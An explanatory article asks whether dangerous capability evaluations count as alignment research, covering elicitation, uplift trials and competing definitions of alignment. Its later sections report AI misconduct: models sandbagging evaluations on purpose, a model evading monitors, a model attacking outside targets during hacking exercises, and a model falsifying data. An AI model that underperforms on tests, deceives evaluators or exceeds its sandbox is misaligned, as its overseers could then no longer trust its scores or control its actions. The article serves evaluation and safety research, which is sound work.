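# Whether dangerous capability evaluations count as alignment research

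## What a dangerous capability evaluation is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a weapon or running AI research without people. Some researchers count this work as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Others call it technical support for governance, or say it is really capability research, which makes AI systems more capable.

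Several kinds of organisation run these tests in 2026. Large developers have their own teams. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, mostly tests whether models can work alone on long technical tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that CAISI develop test protocols with other federal agencies and the national laboratories.

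### Capability and propensity

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They wanted developers to assess a model's capability to cause extreme harm and, separately, its propensity to use its capabilities that way. By "extreme" they meant on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They called tests of propensity "alignment evaluations", but that name does not settle which research field either kind of test belongs to.

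"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the model is misused or misaligned. A capability evaluation therefore assumes misuse or misalignment and measures only the harm the model could then do. CSIS points out that an obedient model that helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned.

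*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects to the whole category. It argues that most capabilities can be dangerous if used in a particular way, that most people have many of the capabilities on such lists, and that norms and incentives keep most people from using them for harm. It concludes that researchers should look for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. The objection has some force against a bare list of capabilities, since Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful skills, such as understanding text, that matter for nearly every harm they name. It has less force against a test that starts from a particular harm. CSIS, for example, counts a skill as dangerous only if it eases a constraint that would otherwise hold an actor back on a plausible route to harm, so the ability to write fluent propaganda matters little if the actor has no audience.

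### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to a specific harm, including who would act and what they lack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattack. The actor is a technical non-expert who cannot find and exploit flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. The worry is that an AI system could raise this person's ability by one tier, to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The paper proposes testing the easiest paths first, because a model too weak to support the crudest attack is unlikely to support a harder one.

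Evaluators cannot test a model's ability to attack a real power grid, so they choose a proxy task. For hacking, this is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built system and retrieves a hidden string of text. Evaluators also cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI help, so they can instead give the model a multiple-choice test on part of the science. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives ethics and cost as the reasons for using such substitutes.

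The evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, as attackers would, by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. This step is called elicitation. They then score the result, which may be the share of tasks the model completes alone. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the score is the difference between the two groups' performance. Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, a level at which a developer or a law requires stronger precautions. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the developer has to show that the system scored no higher than an apprentice would on the chosen tasks.

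Each step of the argument needs an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues state explicitly so that critics can challenge it. One assumption is that the list of threat models is complete. They concede that it may not be for new kinds of cyberattack, so they rely on monitoring after release to catch those. Another is that a system that fails the exercises would also fail at a real attack.

A dangerous capability evaluation can use the same questions and scoring as an ordinary benchmark, but the two are designed differently. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes, who co-founded METR and leads its research, told Filan that a benchmark is usually a data set, often built with no specific goal or with some abstract ability in view. METR starts with a story about how something very bad might happen, identifies the activities that the story requires of the model, turns these into tasks that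 a computer can run repeatedly, and then looks for shorter and cheaper tasks that still track the expensive ones. The product is a protocol. It tells the evaluator, for example, to remove spurious failures on a set of practice tasks before running the real ones, and it lists signs that the measurement has gone wrong. Barnes did not think the word "evaluation" mattered much, and allowed that the end product might look a lot like a benchmark. The evaluators add an account of how much evidence a score gives about a particular danger. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of European Commission workshops, similarly says that a suitable test must be "specific", meaning sufficiently tied to the risk under assessment.

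The decision rule matters as much as the tasks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report how Amazon tested a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before release. Amazon recruited people with a little relevant education and gave some of them the model and others only public tools such as web search. Experts graded the participants' plans without knowing which group had written them. The model reached expert level in all four domains by one criterion, whether the instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. It met the other criterion, material uplift, only in the radiological domain. Material uplift means a statistically significant improvement over public tools. A developer free to choose between these criteria after seeing the data could have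 reported either result, which is why Gupta and colleagues insist on fixing them in advance.

### The one-sided inference and the threshold rule

If a model completes a task, and evaluators have ruled out luck and contamination (the presence of the answers in the training data), the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it may instead have refused, misread the required format, lacked a tool, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

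Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. Other researchers then changed the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The same model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the original 5% as the model's upper limit would have been badly wrong.

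The distance between the performance that evaluators obtain and the best that anyone could obtain is the elicitation gap. It gives a rule for claims of safety. A developer may say that a model is below a threshold T only if

measured score + upper bound on the elicitation gap < T.

Suppose the threshold is 50% on some set of hacking tasks and the evaluators measure 30%. If they can justify an upper bound of 15 points on the gap between the measured score and the model's best performance, its best performance is at most 45%, and the claim that it is below the threshold holds. If they can only justify a bound of 25 points, its best performance might be 55%, so they have not shown whether the model is below or above the threshold. A careful evaluator also adds a margin for sampling error, which is roughly 13 points in each direction for a score of 30% on 50 independent tasks.

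The conclusion then depends on how the bound is set. Barnes (2024), in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, suggested measuring how much a given amount of elicitation work improves current models, and leaving that much room beneath the threshold. This requires a suitable scale, and METR (2024) asks for a continuous, evenly spaced measure of danger on which one can state a safety buffer and forecast when models will use it up. Past gains from elicitation vary widely, though. Two weeks of concentrated work on the scaffold raised a leading model's score on one of AISI's sets of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A gain of that size would put the model in the example at 40%, safely below the threshold, while a 66-point gain like GPT-4 Turbo's would put it at 96%.

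Barnes answered "Basically we can't" when asked how METR could be confident that weak elicitation was not the only thing keeping a model below a threshold. Evaluators can easily fix failures that are obvious from the transcripts, such as a refusal or an answer submitted far too early. Barnes was willing to accept some uncertainty about gains that would take a skilled team months to achieve, because a terrorist group that had stolen a model would need the same skilled labour. The size of the elicitation gap that evaluators can safely ignore therefore depends on the actor in the threat model, and may be smaller for a state than for a lone amateur.

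Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all with current methods. That seems close to right for strong models but too strong a claim for weak ones. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which can be judged unlikely to cause a catastrophe because its abilities fall far short of what one would require. It rates this kind of argument as weak in scalability, since systems able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. There is also a little reassuring evidence. Barnes told Filan that, after testing GPT-4 before its release, the evaluators forecast how quickly the public would get more out of it than they had, and the outcome was at the low end of their expectations.

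Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle work for misuse, because evaluators need only outperform the attackers. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Outperforming attackers also doesn't address the risk of a misaligned system acting on its own, which could use abilities that no evaluator had found.

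### What a proxy leaves out: two biology studies

Even with perfect elicitation, an evaluation measures performance on a proxy for the dangerous capability. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from biology, because researchers there have measured both the writing of laboratory instructions and the laboratory work itself.

AISI had non-experts write experimental protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI scores the feasibility of AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and has checked selected protocols in a laboratory. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with a model, not 94%. The effect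 is still large, and chance is unlikely to explain it because the lower bound of the interval is well above one.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups for a laboratory study. One group of 77 could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had objectives but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group they were in. The main outcome was completion of the three core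 tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved.

The models may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial, by their later calculation, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The one-sided inference applies to trials of people as well as tests of models, but this trial also suggests an upper limit. An effect much above 2.6 looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

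The result still surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the trial, recalls that one of the models used, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another explanation is that novices did not know what to ask or could not recognise a wrong answer.

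A third explanation is that the models gave some participants bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at one planning step that can be done entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants in the AI group as passing it. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a workable plan, and 12 of these succeeded at the task. That makes the success rate in the hands-on part as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Some of those with bad plans would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway, but bad advice accounted for part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several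 of the mistakes.

The trial was also a proxy. It made the participants' job easier than a real attacker's by supplying the laboratory and materials and by splitting the work into separate tasks. But it may also have made the models look weaker than they are, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Neither study, then, measures the probability that an amateur with a chatbot succeeds, and a threshold written in terms of that probability needs an argument to connect it with either score. That argument also goes out of date as new models are released, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

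## What counts as alignment research, and where evaluations fall under each definition

In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment, and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. According to the US Department of Commerce, Christiano would instead design and run tests of frontier models in the new job, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security.

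The appointment started an argument about terminology on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*. One commenter feared that the institute's parent agency, which sets industrial standards, was the wrong home for alignment research. Another saw no evidence that Christiano planned to do any there. The first commenter used "alignment research" to mean AI safety research in general, and was willing to call METR's work that. The second objected to using the term for "research that investigates whether models can do particular things", but didn't much like the alternatives.

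A third participant blamed the history of the word. In this account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to replace the term "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment". The institute wanted a neutral name for the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe. Russell and later Christiano promoted a narrower sense, now often called intent alignment, which concerns what an AI system is trying to do. Both senses survived, and this participant had given up hope of uniform usage.

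### Research into making models aligned

The simplest definition of alignment research is based on the property that the research tries to change. One participant in the LessWrong discussion defined it as research into making models aligned, for example so that they don't perform much worse than they can and don't deliberately try to kill people. The participant wrote that ARC does alignment research by this definition, while METR and Redwood Research do not.

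The narrow definition leaves out Redwood Research because Redwood became known for AI control, even though it described itself in October 2021 as a lab "focusing on applied AI alignment". Control research assumes that AI systems may be misaligned and working against their developers, and looks for ways to limit the damage while still getting useful work out of them. Dangerous capability evaluations start from much the same assumption, so the narrow definition leaves them out for the same reason.

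The first half of that definition does give capability measurement a role, because judging whether a model performs much worse than it can requires an estimate of what it can do. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks when asked normally, and 60% after extra training that teaches it nothing new about hacking. The 30-point shortfall may be a failure of alignment in this sense. The 60% figure alone doesn't measure alignment, but nobody could find the shortfall without it. A test for sandbagging is therefore on the border of the definition, while an ordinary hacking test is outside it.

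Another participant preferred a wider definition, under which alignment research is AI research aimed at making it possible to do ambitious things safely with sufficiently capable AI. This covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, even if its only immediate benefit is that people can predict the system better. It also covers making a system too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators while keeping it superhuman at nanotechnology. It excludes disconnecting the system's computers from the internet, because that changes the AI's surroundings rather than the AI. A hacking test could qualify, since it helps people predict what a system might do and check whether an attempt to remove a capability has worked.

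The objection to this wider sense was that people would call an AI aligned even if it wanted to murder everyone and merely couldn't get away with it. That is a good reason to distinguish "safe" from "aligned" when reading evaluation results, because a model that fails every hacking test may be safe for now, but its failure is no evidence of good intentions.

### The kind of research

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are good terms for describing AI systems but poor ones for classifying research, because it is hard to foresee what a piece of research will be useful for. One of Ngo's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF made language models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers who disagree about which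 dangers are likely also disagree about which effects are welcome. Ngo also thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance in some narrow application and won't generalise far.

Ngo therefore sorts research by two features that tend to make it useful against misalignment. The first is a focus on rare and severe misbehaviour instead of average performance. The second is an attempt to understand the model's internal workings, whereas most of the field builds things or describes behaviour. These features form a grid, with columns running from average-case through pessimistic-case to worst-case, and rows from engineering through "behaviorist science" to "cognitivist science". Scaling (building bigger models) is in the corner for average-case engineering, and agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what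 an agent is) is in the opposite corner. Ngo calls work near the first corner capabilities research and work near the second alignment research, with a spectrum in between.

Evaluations do not appear on Ngo's grid, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) labels them on very similar axes. It classes all of the following as behaviourist science:

- capability evaluations in general, and tests of long autonomous tasks, as average-case;
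- tests for sandbagging, and for help with biological and chemical weapons, as pessimistic-case;
- tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, as worst-case.

If we count steps across the grid from the scaling corner, scaling scores 0 and agent foundations scores 4. Capability evaluations in general score 1, sandbagging tests score 2, and self-replication tests and AI control both score 3. RLHF scores only 1, although it is among the most widely used ways of getting models to do what developers want. That is strange if alignment research means research that makes models aligned, but less strange on Ngo's approach, which favours the kinds of work most likely to hold up against rare failures that nobody has seen yet.

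An evaluation could arguably belong in either the average-case or the worst-case column. A score on 50 hacking tasks is an average, but evaluators try to elicit the model's best performance and assume an attacker or a hostile model, which seems closer to the worst case. The row is clearer, because these tests measure what a model does and seldom explain why. On the most generous reading, then, a dangerous capability evaluation falls in the same cell as AI control, next to the alignment cell.

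A reviewer of Ngo's post reworded its two axes and added two more. In the reviewer's version, research should explain underlying mechanisms rather than register trends, and it should be robust, meaning that it works where even one failure is unacceptable. It should also be precise and illuminate the human side of the problem, since people are confused about their own preferences. Capability evaluations do poorly on the first two criteria. The cyberattack safety case by Goemans and colleagues, for example, relies on monitoring after release to catch unforeseen attacks, so it has to tolerate some failures. Human uplift trials do study people, but they measure what people can do with a model rather than what they want from it. Evaluations do better on precision, but the reviewer warned that research can be precise without explaining anything, citing scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's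 performance to its size and training.

### The purpose of the research

Dangerous capability evaluations qualify most easily when alignment research is defined broadly by its purpose, as any technical research meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Arb Research defines AI safety in roughly this way, as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. The word "unintended" makes misuse an awkward case, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a weapon intends the effects. Arb Research accordingly lists misuse among the subjects it leaves out, yet its section on evaluations has an entry for weapons of mass destruction.

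A bigger difficulty is that the same work can serve different purposes. If two teams wrote identical hacking tests, one to warn a government and the other to sell a security product, only the first would be doing alignment research. If a company trained the most capable model it could afford, sincerely intending to study how to align it, the training run would also count, which seems too generous. Defining alignment research by its purpose would also make it impossible to classify a paper without knowing what its authors intended.

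One can judge research by its expected effects instead of the intentions behind it. A forum user, TW123, proposed replacing the question of whether a company's work is "real alignment" with two others. The first is whether the research has a real chance of reducing existential risk, after accounting for any harm it does by changing how soon powerful AI arrives. The second is whether the market, the government, public opinion and similar forces give people too little incentive to do it.

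This is probably the better question for someone choosing a job or making a grant, although it raises Ngo's problem again, that effects are hard to predict. For dangerous capability evaluations, the first part of the answer depends on whether they speed up AI development. The second part varies from test to test. Arb Research lists the funders of capability evaluations as "basically everyone" and estimates that more than 100 people work on them full-time, so the field as a whole is no longer neglected. But a developer has much stronger commercial reasons to test how well its model writes software than how well it helps an amateur grow a virus.

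### Where organisations put evaluations

METR's history is the obvious evidence for counting evaluations as alignment research. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the Department of Commerce credits Christiano with launching the work. In September 2023 the team announced it would leave ARC, and on December 4 it became METR, describing the move as the end of an incubation period.

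This shows that some alignment researchers thought evaluations worth doing, but neither this nor the later separation settles whether evaluations are alignment research. Christiano also pioneered RLHF while running an alignment team, and that doesn't make every use of RLHF to make a product more helpful alignment research. METR's description of its work doesn't depend on its origins either. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR gives its top priority as developing "the science of evaluations" and says it wants to build protocols that a government, a developer's own staff or another outside group could use.

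The large developers mostly treat capability testing as part of safety but give it to different teams from alignment. In Arb Research's list of teams for 2025, Google DeepMind has one group for evaluations, threat models and its safety framework, and another for control and alignment evaluations. This split is close to the distinction between capability and propensity. Anthropic has an Alignment Evals team and a separate Frontier Red Team. OpenAI has an Alignment team and a Preparedness team, which wrote the company's framework for managing severe risks. AISI, whose main work is testing, also has an alignment team with its own research agenda.

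Organizations outside the AI companies classify evaluations less strictly. Arb Research gives evaluations their own section, but its entry for "capability evals" covers tests of "a certain capability or propensity" and includes Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing how models behave. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, avoided the question of whether evaluations count as alignment research by offering $40 million across 21 areas of "technical AI safety".

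The table applies the four definitions to four pieces of work. The third column gives the number of steps (0 to 4) from the scaling corner of Ngo's grid.

| Piece of work | Does it make models aligned? | Steps towards alignment on the grid | Is its purpose to reduce catastrophic risk? | Where do organisations usually put it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test of hacking ability | No | 1 | Yes, if safety is the reason for running it | Evaluations or risk assessment |
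| A test for sandbagging | Borderline: it can detect a failure of alignment but doesn't correct one | 2 | Yes | Evaluations |
| A method that trains deception out of a model | Yes, if it works | 1 or 2, depending on how rare the deception is | Yes | Alignment |
| A study of how far AI can automate AI research | No | 1 | Yes, if safety is the reason for doing it | Evaluations |

The hacking test and the study of research automation clearly count as alignment research only if the field is defined by purpose. The method for removing deception fits every definition well except the grid, where it rates no higher than the sandbagging test. That low rating makes some sense, because training that stops visible deception might also produce a model that deceives more carefully, and an engineering result alone would not distinguish that model from an honest one.

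### Does diagnosis count?

The best argument for excluding capability evaluations from alignment research is that measuring what a model can do, even perfectly, does not change how aligned the model is. The natural reply is that medicine includes diagnosis as well as treatment, so a blood test is part of medicine even though it doesn't cure anything.

The reply is right that the argument for excluding dangerous capability evaluations, as it stands, would exclude too much other work. If alignment research had to change the model, interpretability research that leaves the model unchanged would not count, and neither would an alignment evaluation that only catches the model lying. Most of the theoretical work that ARC was set up to do would not count either.

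But a diagnostic test has to give different results for the sick and the healthy, and most capability tests don't do this for alignment. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a certain model is misaligned. It then completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If an aligned model with the same skills would be just as likely to get that score when told to try, the chance that this one is misaligned is still 10%. Now suppose the evaluators give it an opportunity to deceive its operators, in a test that catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the test flags this model, the chance that it is misaligned rises to

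(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%.

The medical comparison works for alignment evaluations because they diagnose misalignment, which an ordinary hacking test does not do. The score on a hacking test can still depend on alignment if the model sandbags, because a misaligned model may have a reason to hide its skills that an aligned one lacks.

What the hacking test does inform is how much a misaligned model would matter. For the risk from misalignment, one can write

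expected harm = probability that the model is misaligned × harm it would then do.

Alignment research tries to reduce the first factor, and alignment evaluations estimate it. A capability evaluation helps estimate the second. It is similar to an epidemiologist's estimate of how far an infection would spread, which is useful to hospitals and health ministries whether or not there is a cure. For misuse, the first factor is instead the chance that someone uses the model to cause harm.

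### Technical AI governance

The second factor matters most to people who decide whether to release a model, how closely to guard it and what to require of its developer. Technical work that supports these decisions is called technical AI governance. It includes tests of AI systems and methods for checking developers' claims about them. "Governance" here covers decisions inside companies as well as laws.

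Dangerous capability evaluations fit this category better than they fit alignment research in the narrow sense. Arb Research says their main use is showing developers and regulators which security measures are already necessary. The evaluations' distinctive features, such as a threshold fixed in advance, make sense mainly as preparation for a decision. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it natural for METR and Google DeepMind's evaluators to work out how to test for a danger, and for regulators with legal authority to turn the results into explicit standards.

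The commenter who worried about Christiano's new employer expected the job to involve open-ended research in a field without settled concepts, although the name might suggest that the science is finished and only the rules remain to be written. The commenter argued that a standards agency would suit this work badly, whatever anyone called it. The point was sensible because the disagreement was not about the label. The gap between test scores and laboratory results in biology suggests that the research is far from routine.

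Someone else in the discussion proposed a different split, in which "AI safety" covers measurement and control, "alignment" covers getting a system to do what its operators want, and "value-alignment" covers getting it to care about what people need. METR and Redwood would fall mainly under "AI safety", though the three categories overlap a good deal. This split usefully keeps evaluators and control researchers together, but it limits "AI safety" to one part of the field when many people already use the term for the whole.

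### What depends on the label

Funding is one reason people care what counts as alignment research. An earlier review in Arb Research's series, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, warned that people would misuse the word "alignment" because it is confusing and "attracts money and goodwill". The reviewers had already partly abandoned the term "AI safety" for similar reasons. A donor who wants to fund methods that change how models behave could give to an "alignment" fund and find that much of the money had gone to measuring what models can do. The donor might approve, but should know how the money is used.

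Counts of researchers depend even more on the definition. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. It also estimates that, across the industry, more than 500 people work in some sense on adjusting models' behaviour after their main training, and over 100 work on capability evaluations. Under the narrow definition, only the first group are alignment researchers. Under Ngo's definition, neither group is near the alignment end of the spectrum. Someone counting by purpose would include most of the evaluators, and would have to work out how many of the 500 are there to make a better product. Ngo adds that comparing the numbers of alignment and capability researchers is misleading anyway, because most people in machine learning are neither.

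TW123 suspected that people who argue about whether some work counts as alignment often want to know whether the person doing it is a good person. Evaluators shouldn't need the label to show that, because finding out that a model can help make a weapon is worthwhile whatever the work is called. The label matters more when a company uses it to describe its own work. If a developer doubled its testing staff and reported that it had doubled its alignment research, it would still have no more people working on what its models try to do.

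## Where measuring capability and measuring alignment overlap

The argument that a hacking test is not alignment research depends on cleanly separating what a model can do from what it tries to do. If the two are independent, there should be examples of models that are both dangerous and misaligned, only dangerous, only misaligned, and neither.

As far as anyone knows, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is neither dangerous nor misaligned. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used it as their example of a weak model they could trust. They also trained a larger Llama model, called Cedar, to hide its abilities. Cedar is misaligned but not dangerous, because even at full strength it is only about as capable as a model that anyone can download.

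GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the best candidate for a model that is dangerous but not misaligned. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The system card also rates Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth combination, dangerous and misaligned, fits an unreleased OpenAI model that led an attack on the company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026.

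Astra's place among the four is the least certain. AISI put it in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but alignment requires good behaviour in every situation that matters, and no test covers them all. "Dangerous and not shown to be misaligned" would be a fairer description of most models that people put in this category.

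### Sandbagging

A capability score is valid only if the model is trying, so every dangerous capability evaluation makes an assumption about alignment, that the model is not holding back on purpose. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains why a scheming model, one that hides its real goals from its developers, might hold back on these tests in particular, because a high score could lead to closer scrutiny or no release at all. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid having capabilities removed.

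Evaluators would not need the assumption if they could catch a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether this was possible with a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did badly on some tests unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The trigger gave no help with the task but raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. The third benign model, Yew, was a copy of the small trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing.

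The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each of the two sandbaggers was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any benign model was. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models.

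| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
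| Yew | Benign, padded copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have been right for three. In the first phase, the team even wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying, and it was highly suspicious of Yew, although Yew was the same model as the trusted reference the team had been given.

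Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate the small model, including its mistakes. Prompting failed because some benign models improved more than Cedar. Probes did better, consistently giving Cedar high deception scores, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

The most effective method was to train a model on one correct worked example from the test itself, which brought out Cedar's full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. The hidden trigger raised that score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. The training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, even though Baobab was not sandbagging.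 It therefore could not reliably identify sandbagging, although it reliably removed it. Training on different tasks did not work when a model sandbagged selectively, and training a model not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples from the evaluation to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This is sensible advice for someone who only needs a valid score, because the evaluator no longer has to know why the model was underperforming. But the evaluator still has to assume that the training worked, and that depends partly on the model's intentions, since a scheming model might perform well on examples that look like training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Cedar and Oak had no goals to protect, so they may have been unusually easy cases. The Decoder, reporting on later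 work, adds that the model must be unable to tell training from deployment. Open-ended research may also have no correct examples to train on.

Other experiments show how much a test's stated purpose can affect whether a model sandbags. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, ordinary data-analysis questions and told it to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. With no further context, it never sandbagged. When a note described the questions as a test for dangerous capabilities, where a high score would count against the model, it sandbagged on 43% of them. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the note more believable, the figure rose to 96%.

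If the model could answer 80% of such questions and sandbagged regardless of their difficulty, its score would fall to about 46% in the first case and 3% in the second. Much of the difference arose because, before the extra training, the model often questioned in its written reasoning whether the note was true. When it accepted the note, even without the extra training, it nearly always sandbagged.

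Haroen and colleagues had to instruct Kimi to behave this way. They had first given 13 open models tests that offered a chance to misbehave, and none reliably faked good behaviour without being told to. This suggests that open models did not yet commonly deceive evaluators on purpose, at least in simple tests where the researchers could read the models' reasoning. The strongest models are clearly able to, however. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when told to without its specialised monitors detecting it.

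### Tests of the ability to deceive

Shevlane and colleagues list deception and situational awareness as dangerous capabilities. A person can use a deceptive model to commit fraud, but a misaligned model would also need both abilities to evade its developers' oversight. Tests of these abilities therefore measure capabilities, but ones that are part of a misalignment scenario.

The instructions in such a test usually indicate what it measures. Ordering a model to evade a monitor tests whether it can, while giving it an ordinary job and an opportunity to mislead someone provides some evidence of whether it will. Many tests are in between. In Apollo's work on GPT-5, the goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) significantly influenced how deceptive the model was. The harder the instructions push towards one goal, the more a bad result reflects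 ability and obedience rather than what the model would do unprompted.

Capability and alignment results moved in opposite directions for Astra, which was better at deception than GPT-5.6 Sol but, on this evidence, less inclined to it. OpenAI found that Astra could better control its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. But Astra also misbehaved less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. When Apollo gave both models a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

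Apollo found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was probably being tested. Partly because of this, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Consider again a model with a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a test that catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

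(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

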